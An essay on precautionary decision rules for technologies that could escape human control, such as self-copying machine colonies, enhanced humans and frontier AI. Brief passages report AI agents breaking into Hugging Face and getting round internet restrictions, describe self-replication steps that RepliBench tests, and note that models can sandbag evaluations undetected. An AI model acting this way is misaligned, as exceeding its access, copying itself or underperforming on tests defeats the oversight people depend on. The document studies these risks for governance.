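| The other options could have unacceptable results | Met, if the machines could do great harm after people had lost control | Met only if enhanced people might come to rule or harm everyone else |
| The possible results are realistic | Yes for loss of control, less clearly for hostility | Not for a hostile separation in the next few decades |

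The second condition is the most problematic. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Many people would say this about losing the Earth, and would gladly do without cheaper metal. But anyone who expects posthuman lives to be much better than human ones will care a lot about what a ban would prevent. The condition also assumes that the cautious option guarantees something, but refusing one licence guarantees human control only if nobody else launches similar machines.

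In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. On his reading, they describe a precaution that requires very little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. Many decision rules would recommend such a precaution, so the case does not show which rule to follow when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail. A ban on making posthumans could require a large sacrifice and might also fail.

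*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's rule does not fit even the central cases, and that several practices from navigation fit them better. It adds that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. A captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout and stay well clear of a reef, and asking which of these was the most precautionary would be odd. Similarly, an authority does not need to choose between a weak rule and a strong one before deciding whether to inspect the machines.

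#### Sunstein's rule for catastrophes

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) rejects the strict rule but keeps two narrower ones. He recommends special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, he recommends paying for the option to prevent it later, which is a reason to act in stages.

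Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it would probably make people worse off. He finds it attractive in four situations:

1. The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst case is very improbable, but bad enough to justify the precaution anyway.
3. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.
4. Very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones, which statisticians call a fat tail.

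In the first two situations, cost–benefit analysis may recommend the same thing, so regulators need no special rule. The third situation clearly applies to disconnection, and Sunstein's article *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* names artificial intelligence as a possible example of that situation. The fourth might apply to machines that copy themselves, since a failure that people could not contain might grow until the machines ran out of material. But Sunstein also warns that a new technology may offer an unmeasurable chance of an enormous gain, a "miracle" that is the opposite of the worst case. Maximin does not take such gains into account.

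### A rule that cannot condemn its own remedy

Steel tries to keep precaution from forbidding everything. On his account, every precautionary rule has three adjustable parts: how much evidence it requires, what harm it concerns, and what precaution it recommends. He requires officials to choose the parts so that uncertainty alone does not lead to endless delay. He also requires proportionality, which he divides into two tests:

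- Consistency: the rule that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the first test, officials should prefer the cheaper ones.

Suppose the licensing authority adopts a rule against any act that could conceivably lead to machines nobody can stop. The rule forbids the launch. But if the authority refuses a licence, the consortium could conceivably move to a country without inspectors and build the same machines there. The rule therefore also forbids refusing the licence, so it fails the consistency test.

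The authority could instead forbid an act only if engineers can describe a workable route from it to unstoppable machines. The launch meets this standard if the plans include a chip factory. The refusal does not meet it unless there is evidence that another country would take the project. Under this rule, the authority can restrict the launch without also having to forbid its own refusal.

The next step would be to find the effective restriction with the smallest downside. A complete ban would prevent the machines from escaping human control. A licence for machines that can mine and do their own repairs, but carry no equipment for making processors, might also prevent this. If engineers were confident that the machines could not improvise that equipment, the licence would meet the efficiency test more easily than a ban, because people would still get the metal.

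This is the most usable of the precautionary rules because officials can test it for consistency without knowing any probabilities. They must still make a political choice about what to protect. Some launches are acceptable if the aim is only to avoid deaths on Earth, but not if people must always be able to stop the machines. The result also depends on evidence about rivals, which can change from year to year.

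### One decision under several rules

A table with invented payoffs shows how the rules differ. The authority can let the consortium launch the machines at once, let it proceed in stages, or forbid the launch. The columns describe how the machines would turn out if somebody launched them.

| Option | Continued ties | Peaceful separation | Hostile separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | 40 | −1000 |
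| Go in stages | 60 | 30 | −300 |
| Forbid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst results are −1000, −300 and 0, so maximin recommends forbidding the launch.

Some economists prefer a rule called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the value an option produces and the most that any option would have produced in the same circumstances. For example, if the machines kept their ties with Earth, an authority that had forbidden the launch would have missed a gain of 100.

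| Option | Continued ties | Peaceful separation | Hostile separation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Go in stages | 40 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| Forbid | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again to forbid. But the two rules give the same answer only because the possible losses are so large. If a staged launch could lose at most 1 instead of 300, maximin would still select forbidding, but the largest regret from a staged launch would fall to 40 and minimax regret would select that instead. Minimax regret is more sensible here because it gives some weight to lost benefits. It also requires more information, since calculating regret means knowing how much better one outcome is than another, while maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes.

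#### What the chance of hostility would have to be

Expected value also requires probabilities. Let h be the probability that the machines turn hostile, and divide the remaining probability equally between the other two outcomes. The expected values are:

Go ahead: 70(1 − h) − 1000h = 70 − 1070h

Go in stages: 45(1 − h) − 300h = 45 − 345h

Forbid: 0

Going ahead is best if h is below about 3.4 per cent, and going in stages is best from there to about 13 per cent. Above that, the authority should forbid the launch. These thresholds depend less on the equal division than on the size of the loss. If every friendly outcome were a peaceful separation, they would be about 1.4 and 9 per cent, and if every friendly outcome involved continued ties, they would be about 5.4 and 17 per cent. If hostile losses were ten times as large, the original thresholds would fall to about 0.4 and 1.5 per cent.

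Nobody can measure h, but the thresholds show what someone must believe about it to support each option. A consortium that wants to go ahead at once has to persuade the authority that the chance of hostility is below about one in thirty. Such a precise claim would be hard to justify for machines that choose their own projects.

If the authority fills in the missing probabilities by treating every outcome as equally likely, its decision depends on how somebody happened to draw up the list. With one hostile outcome and two friendly ones, hostility has a probability of one third, and the authority should forbid the launch. If the list had seven friendly outcomes instead, with the same average payoffs, the probability of hostility would fall to one eighth and going in stages would be best, even though nothing about the machines had changed. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls treating unknown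 odds like those of a casino the tuxedo fallacy, and warns that it creates an illusion of control.

People can also give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring better ones. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for doing so: people may dislike not knowing the probabilities, or they may think worse outcomes deserve more weight even when the probabilities are known. It treats the second as a better foundation for precaution. One way to apply this weighting is to start with the value of an option's worst result, then add each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. In this example, the thresholds then fall from 3.4 to about 1.2 per cent and from 13 to about 5.7 per cent. The authority would be more cautious than if it maximised expected value, but could still approve the launch if it thought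 hostility very unlikely.

#### When forbidding has a bad outcome too

The original table assumes a ban succeeds. Suppose the ban instead leads a rival country to launch a smaller fleet of the same machines without supervision. If the machines are hostile, everyone suffers some of the harm, including the country that refused the licence. The other payoffs stay the same.

| Loss after a ban if the rival's machines are hostile | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value |
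|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forbid | Forbid | Go ahead below 3.4%, stages up to 13%, then forbid |
| 250 | Forbid | Stages | Go ahead below 3.4%, stages up to 47%, then forbid |
| 400 | Stages | Stages | Go ahead below 3.4%, then stages |

At a loss of 250, maximin and minimax regret recommend opposite choices. Steel argues from such conflicts that the precautionary principle cannot simply be both rules. At a loss of 400, going in stages is better than a ban, whatever the machines turn out to be like, so no sensible rule would recommend a ban.

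However, an authority should be careful with the argument that somebody else will do it anyway. If the rival would launch the same fleet whatever the authority decided, the resulting loss would belong in all three rows and would give no reason to approve the consortium's launch. The loss counts against a ban only to the extent that the ban makes the rival's launch more likely or more dangerous. An agreement with the rival could prevent the loss, so the authority should find out whether one is possible before treating the loss as fixed.

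### The flagging problem

Roden's own argument about precaution ends somewhere unexpected. After rejecting the strict rule, Roden reasons roughly as follows:

1. A reasonable rule requires some evidence of possible harm before anyone takes precautions.
2. Regulators must therefore flag the technologies that could produce a bad disconnection.
3. Because disconnections are diachronically emergent, the evidence for a flag will appear only when one is about to become possible.
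4. Even cautious people must therefore get into a position from which they can recognize such technologies.
5. Trying to make posthumans, or to become posthuman, is therefore compatible with a reasonable precautionary rule.

If regulators have no evidence to act on, a precautionary rule does not forbid making posthumans, but it does not recommend making them either. An unenforceable speed limit likewise gives drivers no reason to drive fast.

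The fifth step also does not follow from the fourth. Inspectors can learn what a technology could do by testing its parts. For instance, engineers could find out whether a small chip factory can run without human staff by building one in a sealed hall on Earth and switching it off afterwards, without having to give it to a colony of machines in the asteroid belt.

Whether the evidence comes too late depends on how much we require before flagging a threat. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks a threat should count only if it is a realistic possibility. He says the fear that 5G phone networks damage people's health fails this test because it has no credible scientific basis. A threat that fails never justifies a precaution, however terrible the harm would be. If a threat passes, he thinks regulators should require less evidence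 the more serious the harm would be.

The machine settlement could pass this test as soon as the consortium applies for a licence. The authority could see from the plans a realistic way to lose control of the machines, even though nobody could say what they would eventually want. Roden seems to demand too much of the evidence for a flag, since regulators can recognize the ability to disconnect before they can judge the disconnection itself.

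His argument is stronger for research like Boole's logic, because a rule strict enough to forbid that would have forbidden most of mathematics. According to a review of Roden's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, advances in one field also multiply advances in neighbouring fields, so no one controls the process as a whole. If regulators stopped work on processors for the asteroid belt, the missing technique might still come from a company that makes phones. But somebody would have to put the technique into a self-copying machine and launch it, and regulators could still stop that.

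#### Which mistake to prefer

If strong evidence is likely to come late, that can also be a reason to act earlier on weaker signs. In ordinary science, researchers try hard to avoid false positives, since a false claim can mislead others for years. A regulator may have more to fear from a false negative, such as calling a poison harmless. But a system that catches every dangerous project will also catch many harmless ones.

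Suppose regulators screen a thousand projects, two of which could lead to a disconnection (the figures are illustrative). A sensitive test detects both but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, or about 50 harmless projects. If regulators banned every flagged project, society would lose those 50 useful projects in order to stop two. If a flag only meant that inspectors visited and developers reported their progress, the false alarms would do much less harm.

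Toxicologists build in a margin for what they do not know. They often take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for humans. The licensing authority could do something similar with time. If engineers expected the machines to make their own processors in ten years, the authority could plan as if the machines might do it in five, without having to believe the shorter estimate.

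The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Steel examined alleged examples of excessive precaution and found that officials had often imposed no regulation. When they did regulate, the measures were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products that contained saccharin. This evidence is useful for judging labels and inspections, but a worldwide ban on a field of research would impose a much greater burden and could be harder to lift.

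The flagging problem therefore supports early limits on projects designed to become independent. It gives no reason for special limits on basic research with no visible connection to posthumans, and no special reason to proceed with it. Roden has shown that people can continue such research without breaking a reasonable precautionary rule, but this falls well short of showing that they may make posthumans.

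### Bans that people have proposed

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a treaty to ban reproductive cloning and heritable genetic alterations in humans. They feared that posthumans might regard ordinary humans as inferior and enslave or kill them, or that ordinary humans, expecting this, might attack first.

Their treaty avoids the flagging problem by banning a whole type of intervention. It would stop the enhancement programme before the first birth, so nobody would have to predict what the children would do. But a ban that broad could also block treatments that no one expects to produce posthumans. Since 2015, for example, British law has allowed mitochondrial donation, which uses a small amount of a donor's DNA to prevent certain inherited diseases. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported that eight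 babies had been born after the procedure. Girls born this way can pass the donated DNA on to their children, so a broad ban on heritable changes might well have covered the procedure.

No worldwide treaty of this kind is in force. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention forbids intentional changes to the genes of future generations in the countries that have ratified it, which do not include Britain or Germany. National laws go further than the treaties. In a survey published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using genetically altered embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none of the 96 explicitly permitted it.

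In May 2025, three organizations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. They were mainly worried about safety and insufficient medical need, not about a new species. Their call has no legal force. Later that year, the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could safely edit embryos to prevent disease.

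#### Stopping short of superintelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limiting artificial intelligence according to what systems can do. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable humans. Aguirre would not build AGI or superintelligence, but would develop powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties. For instance, a system that is extremely good at designing medicines but does nothing else could be acceptable.

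To enforce the limit, Aguirre recommends four measures:

- developers report how much computation they use, and inspectors verify it;
- governments set hard caps on the computation used to train and to run AI systems;
- developers of systems that combine all three properties are strictly liable for harm, so that victims need not prove negligence;
- the most dangerous systems face the strictest safety requirements before anyone may build or release them.

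He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a few companies make the specialized chips. He would allow people to build more independent systems only after they had learned to do so safely and humanity as a whole had decided to.

This gives regulators something to flag before any disconnection, which Roden's argument suggested they would lack. Computation is easier to count than autonomy, but it is an imperfect measure of what a system can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a fixed cap would allow systems that would have needed 64 times the capped amount at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and developers would have a growing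 reason to break it.

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped found, published a much shorter proposal in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign, and more than 100,000 other people had signed by the end of that year.

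By October 2026 no major government had enacted this prohibition or Aguirre's hard caps, and companies were still releasing more capable general-purpose systems. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation used in training to decide which developers have extra duties, but it does not limit how large a system they may train.

The proposals would end differently. A ten-year moratorium that began in 2025 would lapse in 2035 unless people who still saw a danger successfully argued for renewing it. The prohibition on superintelligence has no end date. If Roden is right that nobody can show in advance that a disconnection will go well, scientists might never reach the consensus needed to lift the prohibition, at least for systems able to live without us. But scientists often agree that something is safe enough without conclusive proof, as engineers do when they approve a new type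 of bridge. The prohibition could last a few years or forever, depending on what evidence the scientists would accept, which the statement does not specify.

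## Acting in steps while options stay open

An authority can permit part of a project, watch what happens and decide about the rest later, instead of choosing between a full launch and an indefinite ban. This helps only if the authority learns something that could change its decision while it can still act on what it learned.

### What waiting is worth

Economists call the extra value of postponing an irreversible step quasi-option value. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a landowner can develop a valley now, later or never, but cannot undo the development. If evidence about the effects will arrive in the meantime, an owner who waits can develop the valley after good news and preserve it after bad news.

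Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value as a difference between two averages of what the land will be worth later:

quasi-option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E stands for the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The first term describes an owner who learns the outcome and then picks the better option, while the second describes an owner who has to pick whichever option is better on average. The informed owner can always ignore the news and make the same choice as the other owner, so the difference is never negative. The difference also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so someone who cares only about average results has the same reason to wait.

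Suppose that launching the machine settlement now would yield 70, but has a 5 per cent chance of yielding −1000 instead (all the figures in this example are illustrative):

Launch now: 0.95 × 70 − 0.05 × 1000 = 16.5

The average is positive, so an authority that had to decide today on the average alone would launch. Now suppose it can wait a few years, and that the delay takes a tenth off the value of every outcome. If it learns nothing, it will launch anyway and get nine tenths of 16.5, which is 14.85. If it learns for certain whether the machines would turn out badly, it will launch only in the good case and get 0 in the bad one:

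Wait and learn everything: 0.9 × 0.95 × 70 = 59.85

The quasi-option value is the difference between 59.85 and 14.85, which is 45.

No real test would catch every bad case. If a warning sign appears in a share s of the bad cases and never in the good ones, waiting is worth

14.85 + 45s

This is more than 16.5 whenever s is above about 3.7 per cent. A sign that catches only 4 per cent of bad cases would therefore make waiting worthwhile, because the possible loss is so large and the loss from delay is so small.

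The threshold rises if waiting loses more value. If waiting reduced the gains by a tenth but left the loss at −1000, the sign would have to catch about 13 per cent of bad cases. If waiting halved the value of everything, it would have to catch about 33 per cent. False alarms matter less than one might expect. Under the original assumptions, a test that caught half the bad cases would justify waiting even if it wrongly stopped a third of the good launches.

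Waiting is not always right, though. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected a critic who had confused quasi-option value with the whole net benefit of leaving land undeveloped. The net benefit can be negative even though quasi-option value never is. If the chance of disaster in the example were 0.1 per cent instead of 5, launching now would be worth about 68.9, and waiting for perfect information only about 62.9. Fisher and Hanemann also warn that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit. Comparing launching with waiting, as above, already includes it, so adding another 45 would count it twice.

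Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. A couple in their late thirties cannot wait ten years for the ministry to decide about the enhancement programme. The OECD makes a similar point about policy costs, which can be irreversible when a country buys equipment that has only one use. An authority that built a fleet of inspection ships for a settlement that never launched would not get its money back.

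### Learning only by going ahead

The example assumes that evidence arrives while the authority waits. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and they contrast it with dependent learning, in which only the project itself produces the evidence. A company may have to drill off the coast of California, for instance, to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting down the forest. The case for doing some of the project is stronger when learning depends on it.

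Roden's claim that people can evaluate posthumans only by witnessing them treats disconnection as a case of dependent learning. Fisher and Hanemann would ask whether that is true, and how much of the project must go ahead to provide the information. An oil company drills a few exploratory wells before it develops a field. Similarly, the authority could license ten machines with a small supply of processors and learn a great deal about how they repair themselves and choose projects. It would not learn how they behave when nobody can stop them, because that information does depend on disconnection.

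Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when people can choose how much to develop, rather than all or nothing. The best first step may then be small but not zero.

The problem is different for the enhancement programme, where evidence comes slowly. Doctors will know about early illnesses a few years after the first births, but nobody will know whom the children marry for about thirty years. A ministry that expands the programme after five years will therefore know almost nothing about separation. If doctors could make changes that the children would not pass on, the ministry could start with those and avoid committing later generations while it waited for evidence.

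### When a rival does not wait

Suppose the authority waits, sees a clear warning and refuses the licence, but a rival then launches the same machines with probability r. If the harm is the same whoever launches them, the refusal prevents it only with probability 1 − r. Waiting is now worth

14.85 + 45s(1 − r)

The rival multiplies the gain from the warning by 1 − r. If r is one half, the warning has to catch about 7 per cent of bad cases to make waiting worthwhile, and if r is nine tenths, about 37 per cent. If the rival is certain to go ahead (r = 1), the warning is useless and the authority loses 1.65 by waiting.

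This treats r as fixed, but a warning might change it. A rival that believed the evidence would usually have the same reason to stop, since its own machines would harm it too. But it might suspect that a competitor had invented the warning to slow it down. Inspectors whom both sides trust could therefore help a great deal, even if their tests were no better than the authority's own.

### Testing a plan against many futures

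The example used a 5 per cent chance of disaster, but nobody can measure that chance. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for such cases. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, whereas most planners predict the future and then choose a plan that suits it.

The approach grew partly out of an argument at RAND in 1982, while British ships were on a two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands. Everyone knew what forces each side had, so sceptics challenged RAND's combat modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to provide insight. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody could trust. Robust decision making uses such models for an easier task, finding weaknesses in a plan.

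1. The people involved agree on their goals, the actions they could take, what they are uncertain about and how all these affect one another.
2. Analysts use a computer to run each plan through hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. They look for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They compare what people would gain and lose by choosing one plan over another.
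5. They improve the plans, often by adding actions to take later if certain things happen, and test them again.

An early study used the method to compare four climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. Its model had thirty uncertain inputs. The analysts picked 1,611 futures that matched the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions for the middle of this century. The combination of tax and subsidies was robust, meaning it did well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. A robust plan need not be the best in any particular future, and unlike maximin, the method does not rank plans by their worst case alone.

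For the settlement, analysts could vary how soon the machines might make processors, how fast they multiply, how long the authority takes to react and whether there is a rival. They would not have to agree on the odds. If they found that a staged launch fails mainly when the machines hold a large stock of processors and the authority reacts slowly, the authority would know which conditions to put in the licence.

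A computer can test only futures that people have thought of, and Roden expects disconnection to involve things they haven't. If the model leaves out rivals, running it ten thousand times won't reveal them. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several different models and working with the people a decision affects, which makes such gaps less likely but can't rule them out. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments that use AI, and concludes that they shouldn't depend on a single forecast of progress up to 2030.

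### Signposts and actions fixed in advance

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands developed a related method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, for managing water. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal, and prepare the next measure before that happens. Haasnoot's team illustrates the method with an invented river, the Waas, where low water stops ships for an average of 29 days a year and the goal is to cut that to about seven. Dredging might meet the goal until summers became much drier. If a new canal took fifteen years to build (an illustrative figure), planners would have to start it fifteen years before dredging stopped meeting the goal.

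They therefore need signposts, which are developments to monitor, and a trigger for each, which is the level at which they act. A good signpost gives enough warning and few false alarms. Disasters are too rare to reveal a trend, so it is usually better to monitor something that changes gradually.

Withholding processors from the settlement no longer works once the machines have their own chip factory. Suppose, for illustration, that the authority needs a year to reach a decision, the machines hold a two-year stock of processors, and each processor lasts five years. The machines could then keep building the factory for eight years after the first warning, so a warning that came five years before they finished would be too late.

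The authority can shorten this period without knowing what the machines will want. It would need only about two and a half years of warning if it decided in advance what would stop the shipments, limited the stock to half a year's supply and sent processors that last two years.

The four things that a successor would need in order to live outside human society suggest signposts for both running cases.

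| What to watch | Machine settlement | Action fixed in advance | Enhancement programme | Action fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Machines build far more solar panels than their projects need | Next shipment waits for an inspection | Enhanced families move to towns with their own power and water | Government keeps these services open to everyone |
| Repair | Machines begin to mend or replace failed processors | Authority cuts the permitted stock | Enhanced patients rely on doctors whom only they train | Public hospitals train their own specialists |
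| Copying | Machines etch working circuits | Shipments stop | Enhanced adults marry one another far more often than chance predicts | Ministry widens access or stops offering the changes |
| Purposes | Machines continue a project after people ask them to drop it | No new machines until engineers know why | Enhanced people seek separate courts or laws | Expansion stops until the legislature has debated it |

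Some signs have innocent explanations. Machines that purify silicon may only be making solar panels, so the trigger for copying is a working circuit. The authority would get an earlier warning, though, by watching for the much purer silicon that chips require. The ministry has to be more careful than the licensing authority because its signposts concern people. It can stop offering the changes, but restricting people who already have them would be unjust, and it should use anonymous statistics instead of keeping records on individual marriages.

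### What present tests measure

The UK's AI Security Institute already tracks something close to one of these signposts by testing whether AI models have the skills to copy themselves across the internet. Its benchmark, RepliBench, covers obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and computing power, copying the model onto new computers and keeping it running there. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. Models did better at early steps, such as getting money and computing power, than at copying themselves and keeping their access.

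RepliBench tests these steps separately and in simplified form, and low scores on it are more informative than high ones. According to the AI Security Institute, a model that can't perform every step probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that can perform each step might still fail to replicate. The Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate without being told to.

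Raizada and Chavarria (2025), in *SOCK*, looked at the whole process of self-replication and found significant obstacles to sustaining it, including models' trouble retaining context. Eight months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that several models had completed the process from end to end in test conditions.

A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Models can underperform on purpose, which the institute calls sandbagging, when researchers tell them to. The institute's detection methods became less accurate when it tried them on a larger model with a more complicated task. By the time of its report, it had not caught any model sandbagging without being told to, but this could mean either that models never did so or that they did so undetected.

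These tests also cover only copying. To assess disconnection, an authority would have to measure separately how much of chipmaking, electricity supply and repair could run without human staff.

### Control that comes too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects every plan of this kind. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

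The history of leaded petrol fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. At a conference in Washington in 1925, scientists warned that lead from exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities. Companies sold the petrol anyway, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. People knew enough at the start to be careful, but correcting the mistake took almost a century.

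Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose faults people can find quickly and correct cheaply. This matters even more for disconnection, because late control could be impossible rather than just expensive. Small stocks and short-lived processors give people more time to correct problems they didn't anticipate, though they won't help anyone foresee what the machines will do.

Roden doubts that people have this much control even at the start. In his book, he calls technology self-augmenting because advances in one field speed up others. For example, companies developed graphics chips for video games, and researchers later found that these chips were very good for training neural networks. Roden does not conclude that technology has aims of its own, since a process that nobody directs need not be moving toward any goal.

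He is probably right that nobody directs the whole, but an authority may need to control only one thing that a dangerous project needs. The machines that print the most advanced chips all come from one Dutch company, ASML, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China. This has held Chinese chipmakers back, although it has also given China a strong reason to develop its own machines. Self-augmentation tends to gradually remove such bottlenecks. The licensing authority should therefore keep checking whether Earth is still the only source of processors, and whether one company's phone chips would now be enough for such a project.

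### Competition and the 2026 calls to slow down

Scientists have occasionally paused their own work. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared making new pathogens. After a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, most of the experiments resumed, with precautions that depended on the risk. The pause was short, few laboratories could do the work, and hardly anyone had built a business on it.

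AI developers had far more to lose by 2026. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, and OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

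In September, some of the people building these systems called for slower progress. NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

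Ten days after Amodei's essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. Later that month, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary, and it has no legal force. The next day, 9to5Google reported that Google had announced a new frontier model.

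So a company can stop valuable work within days, at least when its own system has just done something alarming. The evidence that companies can pause together is much weaker. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue, and acted after an accident rather than at a signpost agreed beforehand. Meanwhile, its rivals kept releasing models. A few weeks is a short time to judge proposals for global cooperation, so their lack of success by early October doesn't show that they will fail.

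Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why companies do too little of this. Everybody benefits when a developer is ready to stop, but the developer bears most of the cost. A trigger that goes off for no good reason also loses credibility, which creates pressure to relax it. Mengesha cites experiments in which a group suffers a loss unless its members together contribute enough to avoid it. When the players don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among those who would prefer to cooperate. Nobody knows the threshold for disconnection either, but governments could agree to treat the first chip factory in space as the threshold, which would at least give them a shared one to plan for.

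Mengesha proposes a public register in which companies and governments would file their plans for various emergencies in advance. One such emergency, which existing company policies do not clearly cover, is a model that has escaped from its developer but has failed to improve itself. Those who filed plans could also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they did not act as promised. A rival that could see others had put up money to make their promises credible would have less reason to race them, and the r in the earlier calculation would fall. However, someone must be able to collect the bonds, which is easier within one country than between two.

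### Protecting the future as a whole

Bostrom has proposed a rule called maxipok for decisions that could affect everyone who will ever live. The rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe would be the extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb that may have exceptions.

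Maxipok does not automatically favour humans over posthumans. Bostrom's definition of catastrophe covers intelligent life from Earth in general, so a flourishing civilization of successors need not count as one, even if humans had died out. A permanent ban on posthumans might count as a catastrophe if it ruled out most of the good the future could hold. Maxipok therefore supports temporary limits much better than it does a permanent ban or the reckless creation of posthumans.

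Maxipok's main weakness is that it treats all OK outcomes alike. Suppose one policy gives a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 100, a second gives a 91 per cent chance of a future worth 10, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. Following maxipok means choosing the second policy, although its expected value is only 9.1, compared with 90 for the first. Bostrom could reply that a future worth only 10 would itself be a catastrophe, but then the rule's advice depends on how little a future must be worth to count as one.

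The philosopher David Thorstad has another objection to giving catastrophes such priority. If every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk, removing all of this century's risk adds only one century's worth of expected value, because humanity will probably not survive the later centuries for long. But a measure that lowered the risk permanently, such as a lasting agreement about self-copying machines, would be worth much more.

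#### A long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level, and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best. He calls this second stage the long reflection, during which people would avoid irreversible steps. His proposal applies quasi-option value to civilization as a whole, with evidence from moral argument instead of engineering.

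Robin Hanson objects that preventing every irreversible change would take something like a world government, and that a government with so much power might never give it up. People also might still not agree at the end of the reflection. Philosophers have discussed the good life for more than two thousand years without settling what it is. Roden might add that only humans would take part, so the reflection could leave out the beings it was most about.

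These are good objections to stopping all irreversible change, but much weaker objections to delaying a few specific steps. A country does not need a world government to refuse to license machines it could never recall, and it can discuss the question for ten years without expecting everyone to agree.

#### Choices that cannot wait

Some decisions get harder the longer people wait. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against concentrating on making superhuman AI do what people want and then leaving other problems to it. They say some problems will arrive before such AI does, and some opportunities will be gone by then. Slow institutions also need a head start, and early decisions set precedents. An agreement to share power is easiest to reach before anyone knows who will have it.

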